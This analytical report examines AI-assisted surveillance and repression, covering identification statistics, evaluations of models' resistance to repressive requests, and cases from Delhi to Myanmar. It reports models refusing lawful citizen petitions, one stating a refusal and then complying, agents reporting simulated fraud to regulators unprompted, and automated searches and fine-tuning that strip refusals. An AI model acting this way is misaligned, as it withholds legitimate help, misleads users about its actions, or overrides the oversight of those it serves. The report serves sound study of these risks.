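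precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*).

The researchers report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, the system could find about 9 percent of the people who have one, at 90 percent precision. Among a million people, it would find 9 of the 100 who have a match and make only about one mistake. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 people without a match, so an error rate that low must mean that the system made no mistakes on them. A system that wrongly matches one in 5,000 people who have no match would also make no mistakes in more than a third of such tests, but among a million people it would make about 200, and its precision would be about 4 percent. The test is too small to show whether the system's true precision would be closer to 90 percent or 4 percent.

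### Why a second check often repeats the first one's mistakes

The rise to 62 percent depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. In practice, both may rely on the same phone records, and the same innocent people may look suspicious to both. A journalist who interviews organisers has the same contacts as an organiser, and so does an organiser's sister. A check that wrongly passes only 5 percent of the general public could pass far more of the people whom the first check has already flagged:

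| Check | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Second check wrongly passes 5% | 8,100 | 4,995 | 62% |
| Second check wrongly passes 25% | 8,100 | 24,975 | 24% |
| Second check wrongly passes 50% | 8,100 | 49,950 | 14% |

Using a different company's model may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong 51 times, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converted the overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

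effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, although nearly perfect accuracy would be expected from independent judges.

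Better models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

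None of these tests involved surveillance, where the overlap could be smaller or larger. A check that used a different kind of information, such as a report from someone inside the group, would probably be more independent, but it would bring back the informants the software was supposed to replace. An officer who reviews the software's list may not be an independent check, especially if the officer sees the software's verdict before looking at the evidence.

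### How people hide and what it costs them

Organisers who know about these systems can try to avoid being identified, most simply by writing less. The results for inactive Reddit users and for people who mentioned only one film suggest that this works. It works best for people who start early, because deleting old posts does not remove what existing models have learned from them. But writing less in public also makes it harder to recruit, which gives the ruler much of what an arrest would have achieved.

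People can also disguise how they write. When Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit comments to hide their authors' style, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 16.8 to 10.4 percent. Rewriting gave only partial protection because the content still contained clues. An organiser who describes a dispute at a particular factory reveals something about who they are even if their style is disguised, and leaving out the factory would make the post less useful to the people who work there.

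False details protect people better than masking does. Wen and Li replaced some of the true details with plausible false ones in 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. The models' average success rate fell from 75 to 34 percent, whereas masking names and other obvious identifiers reduced it only to 62 percent. Some models' responses mentioned the resulting contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. The researchers worked from a list of each person's identifying details, while a real writer would have to guess which details could identify someone.

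Decoys can mislead supporters as well as the police, and may endanger someone else. In Wen and Li's main test, the right name sometimes appeared during a model's search, but the model gave another answer. In 82 percent of those cases, it named a specific innocent person. Models can also help people plant false evidence. Opus 5.5 could write imitations that it then attributed to the imitated user for 74 of 166 Reddit users who were familiar to it and whom it had identified from real comments. An organiser could use such imitations to create confusion, but the police could also use them to frame an opponent.

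Meeting in person and writing nothing down would defeat all the text-based methods. It also limits a movement to people who live near each other and already have some reason to trust one another, and it exposes its members to human informants. Such a group will probably grow more slowly than one that can reach thousands of strangers online.

Successful evasion also changes who gets arrested. Suppose half of the organisers whom the first check would have found go offline, while everyone else behaves as before. The two independent checks would then leave 4,050 organisers and the same 4,995 other people on the list, so most of the people the police arrested would have had nothing to do with organising.

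## Tests of whether AI systems assist repression or report users

People ordered to carry out repression may refuse, as the Stasi's local offices did in 1989. AI models can now do much of the programming and paperwork instead if they comply, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do. The tests don't compare models with police officers given the same orders, so they can't show which is more likely to comply.

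### Hall's Dictatorship Eval

For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall (2026) wrote 138 requests modelled on the methods of past dictatorships. Some would help a government, for example by building a system to identify protest organisers by facial recognition, and others would help an AI company, for example by finding its critics in user data. In March 2026 Hall tested five models on them at six levels of difficulty. The easiest requests stated their purpose bluntly, and the hardest were routine programming tasks on software whose purpose was plainly repressive. Other models graded the replies from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

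Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. On the programming tasks, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 declined to improve software for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their work.

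The programming results matter more for repression, because a ministry's engineers seldom have to say what their software is for. A human programmer would probably have understood the purpose of these projects fairly quickly, but might not have resigned over it.

Hall also gives the case against refusal. The same request to score "citizen engagement" could come from an honest city council or a police state, and the two are often indistinguishable to a model. Models that refused everything suspicious would be useless for most government work, and their refusals would let private companies overrule elected officials. Hall argues that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that laws and contracts should settle what they do about it.

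Hall later extended the test to nine levels, with 103 scenarios that model developers had not seen. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the scores of 20 models on 20 July 2026, including these:

| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta (US) | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 85.4% |
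| Grok 4.5 | xAI (US) | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | 53.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 0.0% |

Meta made one of the two most resistant models and also the least resistant one, so the scores depend on choices that a developer can change from one model to the next. Small differences mean little, since the scores of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 differ by a single scenario. Anthropic also has an advantage because it now uses the test to train Claude as well as to evaluate it, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. That cannot explain most of Claude's score, however, because Opus 4.6, which came out before Hall published the test, resisted 83.5 percent of the same scenarios.

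### Requests that sound routine

ChatGPT was much more helpful when researchers asked about surveillance as a technical problem. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) sent 110 requests to ChatGPT's free public website between March and May 2026. It gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests and 40 of the 55 that used known tricks to get around safeguards. It helped most often when a request combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12 cases) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18).

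Some replies stated a refusal and then complied. In the clearest case, ChatGPT said it could not help suppress dissidents, then described how a government might use surveillance to do so. Such replies were uncommon, and only four combined a stated refusal with computer code. In each of the four, the code did something narrower or safer than requested. Two automated classifiers rated all four harmless, so tests that rely on such tools may miss replies that state a refusal and then comply.

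These figures do not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent refined their prompts by trial and error to see what the system could produce, and a single person graded the replies. Some requests, such as planning a city's street cameras, also have legitimate uses. Much of the information is already in manuals and forums. Hussain and Vincent argue that ChatGPT helps by combining this information and adapting it to a particular project, which would help an unskilled user more than an experienced surveillance engineer. They did not test this claim by comparing ChatGPT with an ordinary web search.

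Models also usually do not refuse vaguer requests for power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models requests for help gaining power that did not specify a method. The models refused 3.1 percent of the time when the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 23.6 percent when the user would take it from someone else, and 41.3 percent when the user would take it from a whole society.

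A request to take power that mentions no force or fraud may describe an election campaign or a business plan, so models' compliance with such requests doesn't show that they would help with most coups. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This result bears more directly on AI takeovers, but an agent with bad intentions could choose not to disclose that it is an AI.

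### Refusals that help a ruler

Citizens also ask models for help, and refusing them may help the government. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for refusals of both government and citizen requests.

Liu and colleagues first adapted 96 of Hall's requests and compared a subset with harmful requests unrelated to politics. Four Chinese-developed models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests, and four American ones refused 64.7 percent. Both groups refused nearly all the non-political requests. The gap between the groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When they reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments produced a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini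 3.5 Flash, the two most permissive American models.

DeepSeek refused 79 percent of these requests, but in Hall's test a DeepSeek model complied with nearly 80 percent of blunt requests. Liu and colleagues shortened and rewrote the requests and probably tested a newer version of DeepSeek, so the refusal rate in one test may not predict the rate in another.

Their second experiment was better controlled. An ordinary citizen asked for help with something lawful and peaceful, such as a petition or an essay, for or against a government policy. The researchers changed only the place names and the name of the government. The models refused these shares of the requests:

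| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi K2.6 drew up a plan for a petition in Canada but would not do so for Chinese cities. American models showed the same tendency more weakly.

The Chinese-developed models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express opinions. They refused 41.7 percent of requests to express opposition to a policy and 65.7 percent of requests to mobilise people against it. Even when the citizen supported the government, they refused 23.6 percent of requests to express an opinion and 53.7 percent of requests to mobilise others. This pattern resembles Chinese internet censorship, which earlier research found to be harsher on collective action than on criticism. The experiment cannot show whether Chinese regulation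 caused the pattern, because training data and company policy could also produce it.

In Kuran's model, protest depends on people learning that others will join them. An AI system that refuses to help with organising makes this harder for everyone, without the government having to identify anybody. Refusing to help with criticism is less clearly in the ruler's interest, since governments learn from complaints. Three of the four Chinese-developed models could usually tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify requests, but they still refused some requests for criticism.

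When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 to 18 points, partly because the models more often gave evasive or heavily qualified answers, which did not count as refusals.

Users outside these countries can face the same limits. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models from an Australian internet address. The models refused 34 percent of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries that punish such criticism, compared with 14 percent for five freer countries, according to the Board's *An Export We Don't Want*. *Blind Refusal* (2026) covers models that decline to help people, such as a journalist working under censorship, evade unjust rules. Training a model to refuse more often could therefore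 protect dissidents from the police but also deprive them of help.

### Who can get around a refusal

A determined user can often get past a refusal. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to look for other ways to get what a model had refused, making up to 64 attempts per request. In English, the search succeeded for 74.5 percent of refusals by Chinese-developed models and 40.7 percent of those by American ones. Rates for individual American models ranged from 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.4 percent for GPT-4o. Models that refused more often at first were not generally harder to get around.

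Open-weight models offer even less protection. Anyone can download, run and retrain them, and the original developer cannot see how they are used or cut off a user's access. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that less than $200 of computing could remove nearly all refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. A state with enough engineers and chips can also train its own model and decide what, if anything, it refuses.

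Hall adds that the head of an AI company or a powerful official can always get around a model's safeguards. The head of a company may have access to versions without the public restrictions, or could have staff train a secretly loyal model. Refusals by public models therefore mainly limit people who depend on someone else's system, such as a small police force or an official acting without the ministry's engineers. These actors still matter because they may include plotters who have not yet taken power.

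A human who refuses an order can also warn colleagues or the intended victims, so even asking is risky for a plotter. Asking a model carries less risk, unless the model or the company that runs it reports the conversation.

### AI systems as informants

Some models have reported apparent wrongdoing without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report published with the model in May 2025, describes a test in which a simulated drug company was falsifying clinical trial data. The testers gave the model access to email and told it to act boldly in service of its values. It wrote to US regulators to report the fraud. Anthropic said that Opus 4 did this kind of thing more readily than earlier models, and warned that it could go wrong if users gave the model misleading or incomplete information.

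In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025), Agrawal and colleagues staged a wider range of misconduct and found that how often models reported it varied greatly between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions urged them to behave morally, and less often when their task was complicated or they had other obvious ways to respond.

This behaviour is closer to denunciation than to the work of an informant, though without the usual private motives. The tests involved misconduct such as fraud, so they do not show that models would report political dissent on their own initiative. The greater danger is probably that an operator will instruct them to do so. If a sentence about moral behaviour makes a model more likely to report fraud, a government might get reports on "extremism" by adding its own sentence to the prompt, although these experiments did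 not test that.

An AI assistant that reported users to the police could collect a lot of information, because people already confide in assistants, but it would also make many mistakes. If people held 100 million conversations a day and the assistant wrongly reported one in 100,000, the police would receive 1,000 false reports a day.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now. Anthropic reasons that the model's judgement is not yet good enough and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The constitution would not bind an operator who controls a retrained open-weight model.

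### When companies report their users

An AI company can report users even if its model never does. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it sends conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

A case in Canada put pressure on OpenAI to report more users to the police. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content, but had not told the police because it saw no imminent threat. After the attack, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals and said it would now report the same account.

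The case shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting users, because one low enough to catch more killers also exposes many people who were only angry or writing fiction. The risk of repression also depends on who defines a threat. OpenAI's stated criterion is physical danger to others, which leaves out peaceful opposition, but a government could press a company to broaden its criterion, or could legally require reporting. Courts can also order companies to hand over stored conversations that they would not volunteer. The records that let a company detect a police force misusing its model could therefore help the same police identify dissidents.

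### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse certain uses in its contract, before any model receives a request. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The surveillance clause did not protect people in other countries.

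In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused. President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, Anthropic argued that domestic surveillance would violate individual rights and that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a private company must not dictate how the government uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

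Each side has a serious argument. Under Anthropic's terms, executives whom voters did not choose would be deciding what an elected government may do. But a limit to "lawful" uses is only as strong as the law, which a government seizing power may be able to change or ignore. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not accept a contract forbidding the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but not that it planned to use Claude that way.

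The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation illegal. She wrote that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance", as Fortune (2026) reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In mid-October the second designation still stood.

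The Pentagon could still get advanced AI despite Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI agreed in February to supply models for classified work. According to Hussain and Vincent, that agreement also prohibits mass domestic surveillance and keeps the models on cloud servers to help enforce the limits. If they are right, the Pentagon was willing to accept some restrictions, and its disagreement with Anthropic may have been partly about who would interpret them.

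Replacing a supplier still takes time, as the 180-day deadline suggests. An established government can usually wait, but plotters who lost access to a model in the middle of a coup might not have time to find another. The supplier would have to notice what they were doing and be able to cut them off, and this would not help if its own leaders were among the plotters.

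## Case reports of AI used against protesters and opponents

Delhi's police got most of the technology they used at protests in 2026 from specialist surveillance companies, so a language model's refusal to help would have made little difference. The protests began in June, after the authorities voided a medical entrance exam over a suspected leak. About 2.2 million students had taken it. The Cockroach Janta Party, which had started as a joke about India's ruling party, led a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi. On 20 July, about 30,000 people tried to march to Parliament. Human Rights Watch's *Excessive force used against student protesters* (2026), which draws on interviews with nine witnesses, reports that police used batons and tear gas and that the authorities shut down the internet.

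### Facial recognition in Delhi

Police parked two camera vans at the CJP protest at Jantar Mantar. They also gave some officers smart glasses that could compare faces with a stored list of over 10,000 people, according to BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest*. *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) cites police sources who said they were looking for wanted criminals, not ordinary protesters. The police later told India's Supreme Court that between 20 and 26 July the system identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. A "record" here seems to include accusations, because the police also said that the system holds details of people accused of serious offences.

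That number is surprisingly high. The largest estimate in The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny* puts the police database at about 350,000 people, less than 2 percent of Delhi's population. If the protesters were typical of the city, a crowd of 30,000 would include roughly 500 people from the database. Far more than 30,000 people may have passed the cameras that week, or the database may include activists police had charged after earlier protests. Many of the matches may also have been wrong. The police have published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

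It is also unclear what happened to the people the system identified. In late July, police were still investigating whether any of them had taken part in the violence, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* (2026).

The evidence that police used facial recognition to stop people on their way to the protests is weak. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar (*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, 2026) that he had seen police detain students at a metro station, and that officers recognised them from footage by their bags or their style of mask. Officers who had watched the footage could have done that without facial recognition software.

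### When a correct match proves little

Police in Delhi have used facial recognition for longer, with poor results. India's home minister said in March 2020 that software had identified 1,922 people involved in that year's riots in the north-east of the city. More than 80 percent of the riot cases heard so far have ended in acquittal or discharge, according to media reports cited in Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025). One man, whom the reporters call Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail before he got bail. His lawyer says the stone-thrower in the police video wore different clothes from Ali.

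The acquittals do not measure how often the software identified the wrong person. Many of the accused lived near the riot, so the software could correctly identify a man in the alley by his house without showing whether he threw a stone. Courts also acquit people because witnesses are unreliable or the police investigated badly. But the police treated any match above 80 percent similarity as positive, even though a similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. According to BOOM, the smart glasses at Jantar Mantar used a threshold between 60 and 80 percent.

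Facial recognition can be much more accurate than this record suggests. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) includes Britain, Brazil and Israel among its examples of authoritarian uses of facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police, unlike Delhi's, publishes figures. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and reported ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. At that rate, a crowd of 30,000 would probably produce no false alerts. But accuracy does not limit whom the police look for. According to The News Minute, a 2019 newspaper investigation found that Delhi's police kept a set of faces, compiled from protest footage, under the label "rabble-rousers and miscreants".

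### From faces to organisers

The cameras did not stop the protests. Oman Observer's *Modi faces backlashes at India youth protest* (2026) reports that India's education minister resigned in late July and the sit-in ended. In Feminism in India's *Watched, But Not Deterred* (2026), five women who attended describe their fears of being recorded. One was preparing for the civil service exam and wore a mask because she thought police footage might ruin her chances. The reporter met these women through their attendance, so their accounts do not show whether the cameras kept other people away.

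After a protest at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's police concluded that they had known too little in advance about how many people were coming and who was mobilising them. Telangana Today's *Jantar Mantar protest fallout* (2026) reports that the commissioner then ordered officers to find out before each major protest who was organising and funding it, where participants were staying and whom they knew in the city. Police sources said the aim was to assess the situation better, not to prevent protests.

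*Deployment, detention, surveillance* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that before another protest in October, police gathered organisers' personal details, tracked their movements and checked hotel registers. This time they kept the protesters out of Jantar Mantar, but they also deployed officers and detained people, so better information may not be why they succeeded. In July the police had a great deal of technology for recognising people already in their files but little information about organisers. In October they seem to have filled that gap largely with ordinary detective work. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reports that they still want more technology, including AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras.

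### Metro cameras in Moscow

A Russian case provides better evidence of police using facial recognition to catch a protester while he was travelling. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram, and a week later they arrested him in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

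Glukhin took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in July 2023. He could not prove that software had identified him, because Russian law did not require the police to record its use. The judges accepted that it had identified him, partly because police had found him so quickly and the government never explicitly denied it.

Reuters reported in March 2023 that Moscow police had moved from arresting people after protests to detaining them beforehand. Its reporters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and interviewed people whom police had stopped in the metro, some of them on days when the authorities expected protests. Many had protested before, so police were mostly looking for people they already knew about. Moscow officials promote the metro's facial recognition system, Sfera, as a way to catch criminals and find missing persons. It may do that too, since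 the same cameras can search for any list of faces.

### Language models in China's police

China's police are exploring the language model DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, goes further and argues that AI is turning China's system of control into a "precision instrument". It describes how the government uses language models for censorship and surveillance, and to suppress dissent before it spreads. Neither account gives an error rate, and the police may be exploring DeepSeek without getting much use from it.

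Some of the most direct evidence comes from Chinese users of American models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes banned accounts that seemed to be using ChatGPT to develop tools for monitoring social media. One user asked for help proposing a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. The proposal is not evidence that anyone built the system. OpenAI calls its evidence a "limited snapshot" and thinks it reflects individual users rather than institutions adopting its models. China's embassy in Washington dismissed the accusations as groundless.

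In another case, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement uploaded status reports on covert influence operations. According to CyberScoop, the reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek running on local machines. OpenAI could ban the account, but a ban would not affect the local models.

*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13*, from the Human Rights Foundation, describes a leaked database from a city police platform. Its nearly 12,000 entries included foreign journalists, some of whom had never visited the city. The platform combined passport details, addresses, financial data, relationships and camera footage. It is unclear how the police used it.

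Opponents of the Chinese government abroad have also been targeted with fake pornographic images of themselves, generated by AI. One of them, Laura Harth of the campaign group Safeguard Defenders, blames Spamouflage, an online influence network linked to China's public security system, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The Stasi's anonymous letters had much the same purpose. This kind of harassment doesn't require identifying the target, because public critics use their own names.

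Repression in China has not stayed selective, despite good records on individuals. In one week of June 2017, a police data system in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, flagged 24,412 people in the region's south as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called "education and training", and arrested 706, according to government documents that journalists published in 2019. The system named individuals, but officials were mostly searching one ethnic group for signs of religion, foreign contacts and other ordinary behaviour.

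### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photographs. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. In a case in Oregon, an officer testified that the app had given two different names for the same detained woman, at least one of which must have been wrong. A single case is not enough to establish the app's error rate.

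The Department of Homeland Security says the app is a lawful tool with a deliberately high matching threshold. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that agents could trust a match over a birth certificate. *How the AI Surveillance Dragnet Is Powering Mass Deportation* (Ozturk, 2026) cites experts who say the government's surveillance tools directly threaten civil liberties.

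ICE agents have filmed some people who were protesting against the agency, though most of the people ICE seeks are not political opponents. In January 2026 an agent in Maine told a woman who was recording him that she would go into a database and was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no such database. The video proves that the agent made the threat but doesn't establish that it was true. Even a false threat might frighten observers away.

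The clearest American case of selective repression involved less AI than early reports suggested. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas. At a trial that July, an official testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous authors profile people they consider hostile to Israel. The analysts wrote reports on at most a few hundred, and the government arrested several students and academics.

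A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for their political speech. The government maintained that it could revoke the visas of people who supported terrorism. AI may have helped with parts of the search, but according to testimony, the system relied mostly on private denunciations, and officials decided which names to pursue.

### Machine-generated target lists in Gaza

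Israel's war in Gaza offered favourable conditions for better identification to make violence more selective, because Israel's intelligence services had years of data on the territory. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system called Lavender. The officers said that it scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its use after a manual check of several hundred names suggested that about 90 percent were right.

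A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean that about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The officers said the errors included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. One officer spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government AI systems, including Lavender, and concluded that human oversight can have no effect when users don't follow the rules properly, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

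The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This account partly overlaps with that of the six officers, because a database that ranks people would also be a tool for analysts, but the two differ on how much the analysts examined each target. The officers were anonymous and some were critical of the war, but they described their own work, and their accounts agreed with one another.

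The choice of weapon mattered more to civilians than the error rate. According to the officers, the army was willing in the first weeks to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, often at home. Even if the target list contained no errors, a strike that killed one militant and 15 other people would mean that 94 percent of the dead were people nobody had selected.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported leaked figures from an Israeli military intelligence database, which named about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so named militants made up 17 percent of the dead. The army said the figures were wrong. The true share of militants is probably somewhat higher, since some died without being identified. Many of the deaths also had nothing to do with Lavender,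 but the violence as a whole was far from selective.

The officers' accounts also suggest that the list grew longer because the machine could produce names with little effort. In earlier wars the army had reserved home strikes for senior commanders, and officers had spent a long time on each case. One officer said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on slow days the army attacked people with lower scores. But commanders had already decided, after the Hamas attack of October 2023, to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, and people could not compile names fast enough. The machine made that policy practical. Without it, the army might have killed fewer people or chosen targets with even less care.

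In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost. Kalyvas would expect such recruitment when people see that staying out of the fight does not protect them, but hunger, displacement and Hamas's hold on the territory could also explain it.

### Denunciation by phone

Phones have made it easier for people to report others, with or without AI. In March 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission described an app called Nazer, which Iran's government lets police and approved members of the public use to report women who are not wearing a headscarf in a vehicle. The user enters the licence plate, place and time, and the system alerts the police and warns the vehicle's owner that they may impound it. Iran rejects the mission's findings. The app identifies the owner rather than the woman, so a report on a taxi passenger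 punishes the driver. This may help the government by giving drivers a reason to enforce the rule themselves. Even so, many women in Tehran were going out unveiled by late 2025.

Since March 2022, Ukrainians have used a government Telegram bot called eVorog ("e-Enemy") to tell the army where they have seen Russian troops. Users log in through the state's digital identity app, which discourages false reports because the government knows who sent each one. Villagers in occupied territory could use the bot without meeting a handler or waiting for a friendly patrol. The main risk became their phones, which Russian soldiers searched at checkpoints. These reports are easier to confirm than an accusation against a neighbour because they concern an army rather than hidden civilians, and a drone can check whether there are tanks in a field.

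People in wartime Russia have mostly denounced others by older means, though the internet gives them more material. In January 2024 the former wife of a soldier killed in Ukraine posted a video accusing a Moscow paediatrician, Nadezhda Buyanova, of calling him a legitimate target during her son's appointment. Buyanova denied it and there was no recording, but a court sentenced her to five and a half years in prison.

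Someone using the name Anna Korobkova told the BBC that she had written 1,397 denunciations since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, many of them against people who had spoken to foreign media. She did not know most of the people she accused and could find their statements online. The villagers in Kalyvas's account kept quiet because they feared that the victim's family would guess who had talked, but a stranger using a false name has much less reason to fear this. A language model could presumably help such a person write many more letters. Officials would still have to decide which ones to act on, and they might ignore more complaints if they received large numbers of automated ones.

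### Killing informants in Myanmar

Informing can become dangerous when a regime seizes the capital but does not control the country, as happened in Myanmar. The army took power in February 2021 and shot protesters, and many of its opponents then took up arms. They began killing people they accused of being *dalan*, or informants, along with local officials who worked for the new regime. A 2023 study for the Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 6,337 civilians reported killed for political reasons in the first twenty months after the coup. It attributed about 3,000 deaths to the army and its allies and about 2,150 to the resistance.

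Some of those 2,150 people had certainly not informed on anyone. Small resistance groups often chose their own victims and announced afterwards that they had been informants, a claim nobody could check. The National Unity Government, which leads part of the resistance, issued a code of conduct to protect civilians but did not command many of these groups.

The killings damaged the regime. Hundreds of ward and village administrators resigned in 2021, many of them after attacks on their colleagues. These officials registered households and overnight guests, so the army lost the people who could tell it who was new in a neighbourhood. Resistance cells also killed suspected informants in Yangon, the largest city. The army was much stronger there and could patrol the streets, but it could not guard everyone who gave it information.

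Supporters of the coup turned to denouncing people online, where an accuser was harder to trace than a neighbour seen talking to soldiers. They used Telegram channels to post the names, photographs and addresses of people who had backed the resistance online. United Nations experts warned in March 2023 that arrests and violence had followed some of these posts. A pro-army group also murdered members of the deposed ruling party and left its badge on the bodies.

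Myanmar's military regime has also bought surveillance technology. Documents leaked in 2025 from the Chinese company Geedge Networks describe equipment in 26 data centres in Myanmar that could monitor 81 million internet connections at once. Burmese media have reported that the army also checks the identities of travellers and hotel guests against lists of wanted people. But soldiers still have to reach anyone these systems identify. A BBC study in December 2024 estimated that the army fully controlled only 21 percent of the country, though it later retook several towns.

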